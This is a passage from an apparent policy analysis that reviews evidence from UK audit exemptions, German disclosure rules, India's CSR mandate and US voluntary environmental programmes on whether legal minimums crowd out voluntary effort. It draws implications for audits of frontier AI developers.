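| Company has at least one subsidiary | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Number of shareholders | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Company issued new shares in the following year | 15.4% | 11.2% |
| Company used one of the four largest audit firms in 2003 | 6.7% | 3.1% |

The figures come from 15,013 annual observations of newly exempt companies. Companies were more likely to have an audit if their owners found them harder to monitor, because they were more complex or had more shareholders, or if they were about to raise money from investors. Debt made little difference, which is surprising because finance chiefs in a Canadian survey after a similar reform gave lenders' demands as their main reason for keeping an audit. Dedman and colleagues suggest that some British lenders may have asked companies for information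 directly, or relied on directors' personal assets as security.

### Fewer audits each year

Companies that kept the audit benefited, but the number of audits fell quickly. Credit agency figures in Accountancy Age's *Audit threshold rise costs firms £360m* show that companies filed 89,000 fewer audited accounts for 2004 than for 2003, while the government had predicted a fall of 69,000. The £360 million in the headline is the income that accounting practices lost, about £4,000 per audit, and that companies saved by stopping their audits.

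The decline continued after the first year. Among the companies that Dedman and colleagues followed, 71% kept the audit in 2004, 60% in 2005 and 52% in 2006. The sample shrank from 6,274 companies to 3,706, so part of the fall could reflect which companies remained in the data. But the trend persisted after controls for size, profitability, ownership and other characteristics. Dedman and colleagues suggest that some companies were slow to learn that they could stop, and that others first had to renegotiate loan agreements that required an audit.

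The 2004 figures alone overstate how many companies wanted an audit, as do surveys from before the reform. In one survey, 68% of the 352 small-company directors who responded said they would keep the audit if it became voluntary. That was close to the share of companies that kept it in the first year, but well above the 52% that still had one two years later.

By 2006, nearly half of these companies had no audit, though the old law would have required one. Lennox acknowledges the argument that audits are a public good, but replies that this matters little when few outsiders benefit. If a shop has one bank loan, the bank can insist on an audit and the shop can pay for it. The case for mandatory audits is stronger when many people depend on a company's accounts and none of them can demand an audit.

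The UK government kept raising the limit, which stood at £10.2 million by 2016. In Accountancy Age's *Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy* (2016), the UK head of operations at Graydon, a credit reference agency, warned that companies which dropped their audits risked lower ratings and less credit. Graydon wasn't neutral, since an agency that bases its ratings on accounts would prefer audited ones. But its warning suggests that at least one agency still held the lack of an audit against companies twelve years after the reform.

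### Companies outside the rule

Lennox and Pittman studied companies that had all been under the same duty. *When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) studies private companies in Germany and provides some of the most direct evidence on spillovers to companies that a law doesn't cover.

Their prediction comes from a model by the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer. Suppose two toolmakers sell to the same customers in the same region. When one publishes its accounts, lenders learn about its finances and the local market for tools, so they become more certain about both companies. Each company wants lenders to be well informed but would rather the other published, because competitors read accounts too. If a law then forces the first toolmaker to publish more than it would choose to, the second gains less from its own disclosure and cuts back. The first can't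 cut back in response, because the law sets a minimum.

Breuer and colleagues tested this in two settings. The first was a 2007 reform in Germany. German law already required limited-liability companies, whose owners risk only what they have invested, to publish accounts, but the authorities didn't enforce this effectively until the reform. The requirement didn't apply to unlimited-liability companies, whose owners are personally responsible for the debts. The researchers used confidential records from Creditreform, the country's largest corporate credit bureau, to count how often it held a company's financial statements. After the reform, the availability of statements rose by about 68% for limited-liability companies and fell by about 43% for unlimited-liability companies, whose legal duties hadn't changed.

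The bureau seems to have been part of the mechanism. Once it could get one group's accounts from a public register, it had less reason to request accounts privately from the other group. It also estimated missing figures for sales, assets and employees using the accounts of other companies in the same industry. This especially suits weak companies, because it makes a company that doesn't share its accounts look typical.

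Because this first result is a before-and-after comparison, it could reflect another event after 2007, such as the financial crisis, that changed which accounts the bureau collected. The records also show only what one bureau held, so unlimited-liability companies may have been just as willing to provide accounts as before.

For these reasons, Breuer and colleagues added a second test based on what companies themselves published. A German limited-liability company counts as "medium" if it exceeds two of three limits for two years in a row. The limits are €4.84 million in assets, €9.68 million in sales and 50 employees, according to an earlier draft of the paper (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2019). A medium company must publish an audited and detailed balance sheet, an income statement, extended notes and a management report. A small company only has to publish a condensed, unaudited balance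 sheet with short notes. Companies just above and just below the limits are otherwise similar.

The hard part is estimating how much each would have published if the medium companies had been under no such duty. Breuer and colleagues used much larger companies as a benchmark, because these probably publish more than the law demands anyway and learn little of use from small competitors. Larger companies also have more readers, so the researchers divided the number of characters in each filing by its clicks on the official website. The benchmark companies published 365 characters per click.

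Near the limits, medium companies published about 65% more per click than this benchmark (roughly 2.8 extra pages), and small companies published about 35% less (roughly 1.2 fewer pages). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives an elasticity of about −0.5, meaning that when regulated companies disclose 10% more, unregulated ones disclose about 5% less. In a market with equal numbers of medium and small companies, average disclosure per reader would rise by 15%, compared with more than 32% if the small companies hadn't reacted.

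These figures depend on the benchmark, and they overstate crowding out if smaller companies would publish less per reader than large ones even without regulation. If small companies' true voluntary level were 300 characters per click, their shortfall would be about 21% rather than 35%, and at about 237 they would have no shortfall.

Breuer and colleagues have several answers to this. The gap between small and medium companies is wider in industries where companies' fortunes move together, where more medium companies are nearby, and where those companies disclose more. The benchmark cancels out of these comparisons because it affects small and medium companies equally. A wider gap could still mean that medium companies disclosed more while small ones didn't change, so these tests are evidence of the spillover but don't measure its size. The 2019 draft also reports that the method finds no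 crowding out in two settings where there should be none, because either all companies were effectively regulated or none were. Some crowding out probably occurred, but its exact size is uncertain.

### When companies disclosed more

In other cases, companies responded to a mandate by publishing more than it required. In Australia, for example, a law made the tax office publish figures from the tax returns of companies with total income above A$100 million. Tuck School of Business' *When Tax Return Disclosure Stokes Outrage* explains that the first report, for 2013–2014, contained only three numbers for each company: total income, taxable income and tax payable. Newspapers picked out large companies that had paid no tax, and many readers were furious.

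Readers can easily misinterpret the three numbers. For example, a supermarket chain with an income of A$500 million and costs of A$490 million would have a taxable income of A$10 million and, at a tax rate of 30%, would owe A$3 million. A reader who compares A$3 million with A$500 million may think the company has avoided nearly all of its tax, when it has paid the normal rate on a small profit. The company can correct this impression by publishing its costs.

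Kays (2022), in *Voluntary Disclosure Responses to Mandated Disclosure*, found that companies were likely to publish such explanations if the official figures revealed an unexpectedly low tax bill, which threatened their reputation, and they could show that their tax planning wasn't aggressive without giving away anything valuable to competitors. Some companies published their explanations before the official data came out. In a summary for the tax policy website Austaxpolicy, Kays adds that companies are likely to respond this way when they believe that a compulsory disclosure misrepresents them.

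The size of this response is uncertain. Researchers who studied the first release reported in an earlier Austaxpolicy article that a few companies had tried to explain their figures but the great majority did not do so immediately, though the researchers had little time to observe a response. Companies may instead have published more because of the voluntary tax transparency code that Australia's Board of Taxation developed in 2015–2016, which another Austaxpolicy contributor describes. The pattern that Kays found fits a reaction to the official data rather well, but it could also reflect the code, because companies with embarrassing tax figures had the most reason to sign up to it.

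The US Securities and Exchange Commission lets companies black out information in their compulsory filings whose release would harm their competitive position. *Disclosure Substitution* reports strong evidence that companies which redact these filings also disclose more voluntarily. It suggests this is because compulsory filings contain detailed items, while voluntary disclosures, such as a forecast of the year's earnings, give totals. A drug maker might redact the price it pays a supplier, which a competitor could use, and make up for this by telling investors what profit to expect.

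The American result is an association, so it doesn't establish that redaction caused the extra forecasts. A fast-growing company could have both more secrets to protect and more investors asking about next year. Even if redaction did cause the extra forecasts, investors may not have gained information overall, because the forecasts replaced details that companies would otherwise have had to disclose by law.

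### Incomplete and sufficient mandates

Whether a mandate encourages or discourages further disclosure seems to depend on what readers still need to know once companies have complied. A mandate is sufficient if it gives a particular group of readers the information they need. Full German accounts were sufficient for many of a credit bureau's purposes, and the bureau could even use them to learn something about companies that hadn't published any. A mandate is incomplete if it leaves readers with an important question that some companies could answer. The Australian figures, for example, showed how much tax a company paid but not why.

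Whether a company's disclosure is sufficient depends on who is reading it. A bank deciding on a small loan may need only an audited balance sheet, while an investor buying half of the company will want to know about its customers, contracts and plans. The length of a statute is therefore a poor guide to whether companies will disclose more than it requires.

Mandatory requirements that leave out information don't always lead companies to disclose more voluntarily. The pass/fail check in the earlier numerical example was also incomplete, yet it reduced voluntary audits, because middling firms that passed looked good enough without one. In Australia, the missing information made some companies look worse than they were. A company has a reason to fill a gap when readers would otherwise think badly of it and it has a reassuring answer that it can publish without doing itself more harm than good.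 If the gap makes a company look better than it is, we should expect the company not to fill it.

This also limits how much the public gains from voluntary explanations. A company with an innocent reason for its low tax bill will publish it, and one that has been hiding profits abroad probably won't. But readers can't safely assume that every silent company is hiding profits, because some will have decided that few people would read an explanation.

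### Differences from frontier AI

Company accounts offer far better data than researchers are likely to get on AI developers. Lennox and Pittman could compare 3,440 companies with 1,699 others and control for size and performance. The frontier AI laws cover only a handful of developers, so one company's change of policy could reverse the average, and researchers could not tell a general reaction to the law from one chief executive's decision. Creditreform's estimates from similar companies would also be hard to reproduce. Two toolmakers in one region face much the same customers and costs, whereas a safety test of one developer's model may reveal little about a competitor's model with different training and safeguards.

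Accounting also has settled standards. A lender who learned in 2004 that a small company had kept its audit knew roughly what the auditor had done, because the profession had been doing the same work for every company for decades. That made the decision to keep the audit easy to interpret. A voluntary AI audit, by contrast, could be a week of testing or a long investigation with access to internal records. British companies could also hire auditors from a large profession that compulsory audits had helped to sustain. AI developers have no such profession, whether or not the law requires an audit.

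The UK result depended above all on lenders, who lose money when a borrower fails and could use what they learned to price loans. Enough small companies fail every year for rating agencies to check how accurate their judgements are. Companies that kept the audit had better ratings within a year. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm don't lend to its developer or buy from it, so they can't reward it for commissioning an audit. Insurers and large customers could take on part of the lenders' role, but severe accidents should be rare, so they would have few past cases for judging how much a voluntary audit is worth.

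## India's rule that companies spend 2% of profit on social causes

The German estimates are uncertain partly because nobody knows how many pages a company would have published by choice. India's rule on corporate giving is easier to study in this respect because it sets its minimum in money. From April 2014, larger companies had to spend 2% of their profit on social causes, such as schools and clinics, or explain why they hadn't. Some companies had already been spending more than 2%, so researchers could see whether they kept doing so. Disclosure and audit laws rarely allow such a clear test, because a developer's outside testing, for example, might exceed the legal minimum in some respects and fall short of it in others.

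### What the law required

The rule is Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013. As Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) explain in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, it covers any company operating in India that passes any of three thresholds in a financial year: net worth of 5 billion rupees, sales of 10 billion rupees, or net profit of 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time). The profit threshold matters most because nearly every company that passes one of the others passes it too.

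A covered company had to set up a board committee of three directors, at least one of them independent, and publish a policy on corporate social responsibility (CSR). It also had to spend at least 2% of its average profit over the previous three years on CSR. A company with profits of 80, 100 and 120 million rupees would have to spend at least 2 million. Many causes were eligible, but spending on employees, political parties, activities abroad and normal business activities did not count.

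The committee and the policy were compulsory, but the 2% was subject to a "comply or explain" clause, so a company could spend less if it gave reasons. Dharmapala and Khanna found usable data for 53 of India's 100 largest companies in the first year, and only about a third of these spent 2% or more. Nearly all the others gave a reason, such as difficulty finding worthy causes in time. *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2022) describes punishments under the original rule as practically non-existent.

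*The Political Economy of India's Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms* (2025), a chapter in a volume edited by Kevin Davis and Mariana Pargendler, describes how amendments in 2019 and 2021 made the rule stricter. They removed the option to explain a shortfall instead of spending the money, raised the penalties, and required companies with larger obligations to commission independent assessments of what their spending achieved. Most of the evidence on crowding out concerns the earlier, weaker version.

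In the simplest economic model, a legal minimum has no effect on companies that already exceed it. Dharmapala and Khanna's model predicts the same, so any spending cuts by companies that were already above 2% need another explanation.

### How investors reacted

On 6 August 2010, a news report revealed that the government planned to make 2% spending compulsory, using the thresholds that later became law. The comply-or-explain clause came afterwards. Dharmapala and Khanna compared share price movements over the seven trading days around the report for companies with profits just above and just below 50 million rupees. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits a separate curve to the companies on each side of a threshold and measures the gap between the curves at the threshold. Companies above the threshold lost 3.3% of their value relative to those below. A simpler method, using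 companies with profits between zero and 100 million rupees, gave a loss of 2.6%.

A permanent loss of 2% of profit should reduce a company's value by about 2%. The rest of the fall in value probably reflects the cost of running the committee, choosing projects and reporting on them, which Dharmapala and Khanna put very roughly at 1% of company value. If CSR spending had brought these companies much goodwill or many customers, the loss should have been smaller than 2%. Most medium-sized companies had reported no CSR spending before the law, which also suggests they saw little benefit in it.

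The estimates are imprecise. If the announcement had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The researchers found almost no difference when they repeated the test at false thresholds of 100 and 150 million rupees, which is reassuring. But the share-price results don't appear in the abstract of the journal version, *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility* (2018). Companies near the threshold also had little voluntary spending for a law to crowd out, so evidence on crowding out has to come from companies that already spent generously.

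### Cuts by companies that had spent more than 2%

India's securities regulator required the 100 largest listed companies to disclose their CSR spending from 2012, before Section 135 took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna found 55 profitable companies with complete figures for both the last financial year before the law (ending March 2014) and the first year under it.

| Spending before the law | Companies | Average share of profit, before and after | Total in billions of rupees, before and after |
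|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of profit or more | 10 | 2.7% → 2.2% | 16.4 → 13.0 |
| Less than 2% | 45 | 0.8% → 1.5% | 14.1 → 22.6 |
| All | 55 | 1.1% → 1.6% | 30.6 → 35.6 |

Companies moved towards 2% from above and below. The ten high spenders cut their combined spending by 21%, which offset about 40% of the increase from the other companies. But with only ten companies, whose spending varied widely, one or two could account for much of that cut. The researchers also had no control group, because the law covered all 55 companies.

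*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) covers a wider set of companies. Tantri's summary of the research, *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (2023), compares roughly five years on each side of the law. It reports that companies which had spent more than 2% of profit before the law cut their spending from 10.8% to 3.6%, while those that had spent less than 2% raised theirs from 0.7% to 2.2%.

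The two-thirds fall, from 10.8% to 3.6%, probably overstates the law's effect, because high spenders too small for the law to cover also cut back sharply. Rajgopal and Tantri therefore compared the two groups of high spenders. Relative to the uncovered companies, the covered ones cut CSR spending by 7.87 million rupees each, which was about 30% of their earlier spending. The relative fall was about 33% when spending was measured as a share of company assets. This is strong evidence of crowding out, and the true effect could be larger if the law also led some uncovered companies to spend less.

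The companies that cut CSR spending also increased their advertising by about 25%, which cost about as much as they had saved. They wrote less about their social projects and used fewer words that suggested virtue or good products. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), a brief on the working paper, reports that their return on assets fell by 8% on average. Advertising seems to have been a more expensive way to get the benefits that voluntary giving had brought them.

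Dharmapala and Khanna found the opposite among covered companies in general, which became slightly less likely to advertise after the law. Companies that had just started giving may have replaced some advertising with giving, while companies that had long been generous found that giving impressed people less, so they advertised more. Both changes make sense if companies treat giving and advertising as partial substitutes.

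### Total spending

The Columbia brief also claims that the law reduced total CSR spending, which conflicts with the other evidence. Tantri, who co-wrote the research, reports that overall spending rose by 82%. Dharmapala and Khanna's 55 companies spent 16% more in total, and Chhaochharia and colleagues find that reported spending across their sample roughly tripled. The abstract of Rajgopal and Tantri's published article claims only that spending fell at companies that had given voluntarily. The brief appears to have applied a result about high spenders to all companies.

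Dharmapala and Khanna's data can show that total spending rose among these 55 companies in the first year. The companies had to disclose their spending both before and after the law, so the increase doesn't come from companies reporting spending they had previously left out. Rajgopal and Tantri's comparison has a control group, so it is better for estimating how much the law reduced spending by companies that had already been spending voluntarily. It can't show how the total changed, because it leaves out the companies that had been spending little or nothing.

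The totals from larger databases include those companies, but most companies didn't have to report CSR spending before the law, so some of the apparent increase may be money they were already spending but not reporting. We can be fairly confident that the total rose, but less so that it tripled.

Whether a minimum raises total effort depends on how much of the original effort came from companies already above the minimum. In the sample of 55 companies, the ten high spenders had supplied 54% of the money. They would have had to cut their spending by more than half to cancel out the increase from the others, so the total would still have risen after a 33% cut. If they had supplied 90% of the money, the same percentage changes in each group would have reduced total spending by about 13%. Similarly, a minimum audit standard for frontier AI could reduce total testing if a few leading developers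 already do most of it and the law leads them to cut back.

### What the new spending achieved

*Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India* (Bansal, Khanna and Sydlowski, 2021) examined 39,736 companies and found that the law made covered companies more likely to report CSR spending. On average, these companies spent about 1% of profit in 2015 and 2016, half the law's 2% target.

Reported spending might still have done little good. *Beyond disclosure* raises the concern that unwilling companies will comply in form only, for example by sending money through opaque organisations that benefit the companies' own managers or shareholders. Chhaochharia and colleagues note that CSR figures were not subject to an external audit, which made misreporting easier.

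Researchers tested whether the money had real effects by looking at elementary schools, since education received 35% of reported CSR spending. Among districts in the same state and at a similar stage of development, each additional million rupees (about $15,000) was associated with 138 more student-years of enrolment. That is about 7,200 rupees per extra student-year, compared with median government spending of about 16,600 rupees per student across eight Indian states in 2014–15. Districts that received more CSR money also gained more teachers and better facilities.

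Companies might have chosen to spend in districts that were improving anyway. To address this, the researchers compared districts whose local companies had been especially profitable in 2009–2011 with other districts in the same state. Companies tend to spend near their headquarters, so the profitable districts should have gained more from the law. Enrolment in those districts rose faster than in the others only after the law took effect.

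Almost all of the gains came from private schools without government support. Chhaochharia and colleagues argue that general economic growth would have helped government schools too, so growth is unlikely to explain the result. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because parents who become richer may move their children to private schools. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that most of the reported spending was fictitious.

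A legal duty can therefore get companies to do useful work they had no interest in doing, and a classroom they fund is useful whatever their motive. We should be more cautious about expecting the same from compulsory audits, because an audit is much less useful if the company has chosen an undemanding auditor and given it little access.

### Why generous companies cut back

There are three main explanations for the cuts, and they have different implications for a minimum audit standard. One is that the law weakened spending as a signal of a good company. Dharmapala and Khanna give the example of good companies that spend 4% of profit to distinguish themselves from bad companies that spend nothing. A law then makes bad companies spend 2%. If good companies now have to spend 8% to stand out, they may decide it isn't worth the cost and spend only 2% as well.

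The increase in advertising supports this explanation, since companies that had lost one way of impressing customers would look for another. An executive quoted in the Columbia brief said that giving had once built the company's reputation but that "now it's just about legal compliance." But many companies failed to reach 2% in the early years, so a company spending 4% would still have been unusual. The signal may have weakened mainly because outsiders could no longer easily tell whether a company was giving by choice or to comply with the law.

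If this explanation is right, a minimum audit standard would lead developers to drop extra audits they had commissioned to impress customers or governments. They would probably spend more on publicity or certificates the law didn't require. They would have no reason to cut testing they used only for their own decisions. A legislature could limit the loss of extra audits by making extra effort easy to recognise, for example by publishing how thorough each audit was as well as whether the developer passed.

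Companies may instead have come to see 2% as the right amount to spend. In Dharmapala and Khanna's sample, spending varied widely before the law, but a large cluster formed at 2% in its first year. Chhaochharia and colleagues also find a cluster around 2% only after the law took effect. Similarly, after a 1993 US tax law limited companies' deductions for an executive's ordinary salary to $1 million, some companies that had been paying their chief executives less raised their salaries to that amount.

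Bansal and colleagues provide further evidence of a new norm. Before the law, companies spent more on CSR when their peers did, but this effect weakened afterwards. They interpret this as outside pressure crowding out companies' own motivation. A simpler possibility is that companies had looked to each other to decide how much was appropriate, and no longer needed to once the law set a figure.

Under this explanation, developers above and below the legal minimum would both move towards it, even in testing that outsiders never see. The effect would depend heavily on where the minimum was set. If leading developers commissioned six outside evaluations a year and others none, a minimum of one could reduce testing by the leaders, while a minimum of six would increase testing by everyone else. A rule without a single number would give companies less to converge on. Boodoo's *Does mandatory CSR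 reporting regulation lead to improved Corporate Social Performance?* found that listed Indian companies improved their environmental and social performance after the securities regulator required them to disclose their practices. The chapter in Davis and Pargendler's volume also cites research suggesting that high spenders may go further above 2% if the law leaves them enough freedom over what to fund.

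Finally, some of the cuts may not be a response to the law's incentives. Spending as a share of profit can swing widely from year to year even when the amount spent stays the same. A company that spends 2 million rupees every year spends 4% of its profit when it earns 50 million and 1% when it earns 200 million. Researchers who select companies in a year when the share is high should therefore expect it to fall later, an effect known as regression to the mean.

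Dharmapala and Khanna checked for regression to the mean by looking at companies that had spent between 1% and 2%. Because the typical level was 1%, regression to the mean should have reduced these companies' spending, but their spending rose by 0.4 percentage points. The test is helpful but not conclusive, because the law was also pushing these companies to spend more. Rajgopal and Tantri's control group provides a better test. Spending also fell sharply among high spenders the law didn't cover, which suggests that regression to the mean could explain much of the raw drop, but it doesn't easily explain why covered companies cut more.

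Relabelling is harder to rule out. A company might have counted a clinic for its workers as CSR in 2013, then removed it from the figures because the new rules excluded spending on employees. Its reported spending would fall even if the clinic stayed open. A control group wouldn't fully solve this, since companies not covered by the rule didn't need to adopt the official definition. But relabelling doesn't explain the rise in advertising very well, unless companies also moved some promotional spending from their CSR budgets to their advertising budgets.

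For audits, relabelling would change the reported number of voluntary evaluations without changing the actual testing. A developer might rename its existing outside tests as preparation for the compulsory audit, which would look like crowding out, or call a routine internal review a voluntary audit, which would look like an increase in voluntary auditing. Regression to the mean could also mislead researchers. A developer that had just released a major model might have commissioned an unusual amount of testing in the year before the law, and would have done less the next year even without the law.

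## Voluntary environmental programmes in the United States

Some apparent crowding out may occur because companies that volunteered to avoid a law have no reason to continue once it passes. American environmental policy shows how well volunteering works as a way to avoid laws, and whether voluntary programmes achieve more when a regulator backs them.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who didn't live near the plants didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little to improve its reputation alone.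 Jennifer Nash studied environmental codes in several industries and found that trade associations imposed them only where citizens and government thought an industry lacked self-control, was untrustworthy or was inherently unsafe.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no performance targets. Members had to reduce waste and releases continually, but King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar weakness when the developer sets its own thresholds.

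Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outside body had to check it. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The nuclear power industry's programme was tougher. Its association twice passed its own assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

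Researchers disagreed about whether a programme like Responsible Care could work. Executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers at meetings, companies might learn useful methods from each other, and staff might come to share the programme's values. But heavy polluters could join to hide among better companies, and any member could adopt the codes on paper without doing the work. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Without a common programme, each company would have responded to criticism in its own way, and outsiders could have learned from the differences. Legally required audits in the UK hid differences between companies in much the same way.

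King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factories' releases of toxic chemicals. The test was possible only because Congress had made this reporting compulsory in 1986, partly in response to the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox compared each factory's releases from 1987 to 1996 with what they would expect from its size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

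But members' pollution was falling, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look successful. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's view that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

The main weakness of the study is that companies chose whether to join. Members may have had different opportunities to cut pollution than non-members, and the effect of that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and their result was worse for Responsible Care. They found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. In a separate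 study, however, they found that membership substantially reduced accidents. The results may differ because companies used what they learned from the programme where it saved them money. Accidents are expensive for the company, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies free riding as another problem, alongside weak members and unkept promises. A company outside the programme benefits when the industry's reputation improves, without contributing to the improvement.

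The association later made the programme stricter. In a reply quoted by the Duke Chronicle, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He argues that effective programmes need impartial checks and either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of a law. Compulsory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, showed that outside checks aren't necessarily impartial.

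It's hard to tell from one industry's history whether Responsible Care held off any laws. Nick Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, mentions the argument that the programme began as a defence against "an avalanche of regulation". If so, the defence was at best partly successful, because in 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to tighten controls on toxic air pollution and require plants to guard against chemical accidents. Congress might have gone further without the programme.

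### How voluntary action can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why an industry might restrain itself to avoid a law. People harmed by pollution can campaign for regulation, but they have to organise, hire experts and lobby, which takes money and time. If companies reduce pollution first, a law would achieve less. Companies therefore need to reduce it only enough that a campaign is no longer worth the money and time.

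Suppose the public values a pollution cut of z units at 20z − z², so that each further unit is worth less than the one before. A law would require a cut of 10 units, worth 100. If the industry has already cut z units voluntarily, the law would add

100 − (20z − z²) = (10 − z)².

If a campaign costs 36 and always succeeds, the public will campaign whenever (10 − z)² is more than 36. The industry can prevent this by cutting 4 units. If each unit costs the industry 5, it spends 20 instead of the 50 that the law would have cost. (In the actual model, both sides can also spend money to influence how strict the law is.)

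In this example, the voluntary cut harms nobody. The public gains 64, the same as it would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign (100 − 36), and the industry saves 30. Maxwell and colleagues similarly show that, under certain conditions, self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included.

The result can change when a law would also help people who take no part in the campaign. Suppose a second group suffers equally from the pollution but isn't organised, perhaps because its members live far away or are still children. The law would give this group 100 at no cost, while the voluntary cut gives it 64. The group is therefore 36 worse off under the voluntary cut, which is more than the 30 the industry saves. The people at risk from a dangerous AI model include many who will never lobby a legislature, so a voluntary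 deal that satisfies active campaigners could still leave the public worse off than a law would.

The outcome also depends on the cost of campaigning for a law. If that cost rises from 36 to 64, a voluntary cut of 2 units is enough to prevent a law, and if it rises to 100, no cut is needed. A company that expects a weak campaign will therefore volunteer little, however much harm it causes. If the industry promises 4 units but delivers only 1, the public gets a benefit of 19 instead of 64 and may not find out for years. Independent audits could show campaigners whether the industry is making the cuts it promised.

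Maxwell and colleagues also tested this prediction with data on toxic releases. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases more where membership was higher. This fits the theory, but people who join conservation groups might also boycott polluters, refuse to work for them or complain to local officials, which could also explain the reductions. Companies may have had commercial reasons as well. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* discusses the possibility that pollution is a sign of inefficient production, in which case cutting it saves money.

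Later work adds that self-regulation can delay public regulation, though it saves administrative costs. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, 2017) models activists who can boycott companies, companies that can regulate themselves, and a regulator that may or may not be active. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps the activists. With one, companies do so to avoid public regulation, and activists can end up worse off than if private pressure had been impossible.

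### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The model assumes that people demand less regulation after companies act voluntarily. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments with people who can influence environmental laws. Participants said whether they supported strict government measures, such as a ban on plastic food and drink containers, then read about a voluntary programme and answered again.

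The programmes varied in whether all companies in the industry took part or only half, and in whether those companies made a large change or a modest one. For plastic packaging, the large change was containers with at least 70% recycled content, and the modest one was 30%. The other issues were bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides and wind turbines.

In the supplement to the article, Malhotra and colleagues describe five main samples:

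- 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group;
- 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change;
- 1,708 members of the public;
- 923 government officials surveyed in 2015;
- 608 officials surveyed in 2016.

The table shows roughly how far support for regulation changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of these groups. The figures are averages across the three issues each participant considered.

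| Group | All companies, large change | All companies, modest change | Half of companies, large change | Half of companies, modest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 | −14 | −3 | −2 |
| Petition signers | −18 | −11 | −1 | 0 |
| Officials (2015) | −12 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

Participants cared much more about how many companies took part than about what those companies did. Among the Audubon affiliates, a modest programme that covered the whole industry reduced support nearly five times as much as an ambitious one that covered half of it. The general public distinguished even less between ambitious and modest programmes. In two follow-up experiments, each with about 2,000 Americans, both kinds reduced support for a ban by a similar amount.

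The 2016 survey of officials tested more levels of participation. Support for regulation fell by about 3 points when 50% of companies took part, 5 points at 75%, 8 points at 95% and 13 points at 100%. Going from 95% to 100% therefore reduced support by about as much as the first 75% did. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that voluntary programmes had this effect "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published article, they wrote instead that the effect was strongest when every company joined, a weaker claim that better fits the gradual decline among officials.

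Malhotra (2019) describes simulations of how these changes in opinion could affect the balance between supporters and opponents of regulation. Supporters dominated in 68% of cases without a voluntary programme, 16% with a modest industry-wide programme and 4% with an ambitious one. He concludes that greenwashing, in which companies appear greener than they are, may work if the whole industry does it, and that this strengthens the case for third-party audits whose results reach the public.

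These experiments probably overstate how much protection a real programme gives an industry. Participants read a short description of a programme and had to assume that companies would follow it. In a real debate, opponents would tell them that 30% recycled content isn't much, or that companies had broken earlier promises. The officials who responded were also unusual. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and more than three-quarters of those who did worked in local government, although Malhotra and colleagues found similar effects at each level of government in the 2015 survey.

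The importance of full participation helps explain why trade associations make their codes compulsory for members. Full participation may also matter for frontier AI. An industry-wide pledge, such as the White House accord on AI, is easier to arrange among a few companies than among thousands of manufacturers. But a single prominent developer could undo much of the political benefit by refusing to join or by visibly breaking the pledge.

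### When company action increases support for a law

Company announcements of voluntary action can also increase public support for legislation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found this across two studies of announcements about practices such as selling eggs from cage-free hens, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. Such announcements might lead people to conclude that companies are dealing with the problem, or to notice the problem for the first time and decide that it needs a law.

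The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams asked about different kinds of measures. Malhotra and colleagues asked about bans and other measures much stricter than the voluntary programme. Someone who hears that all manufacturers will use more recycled plastic can reasonably decide that a ban on plastic containers is no longer necessary. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practice companies had just adopted. Such a law costs the leading companies little, and their example shows that the practice is affordable. Voluntary action may therefore protect an industry from strict laws while making it easier to pass laws that require what the leading companies already do.

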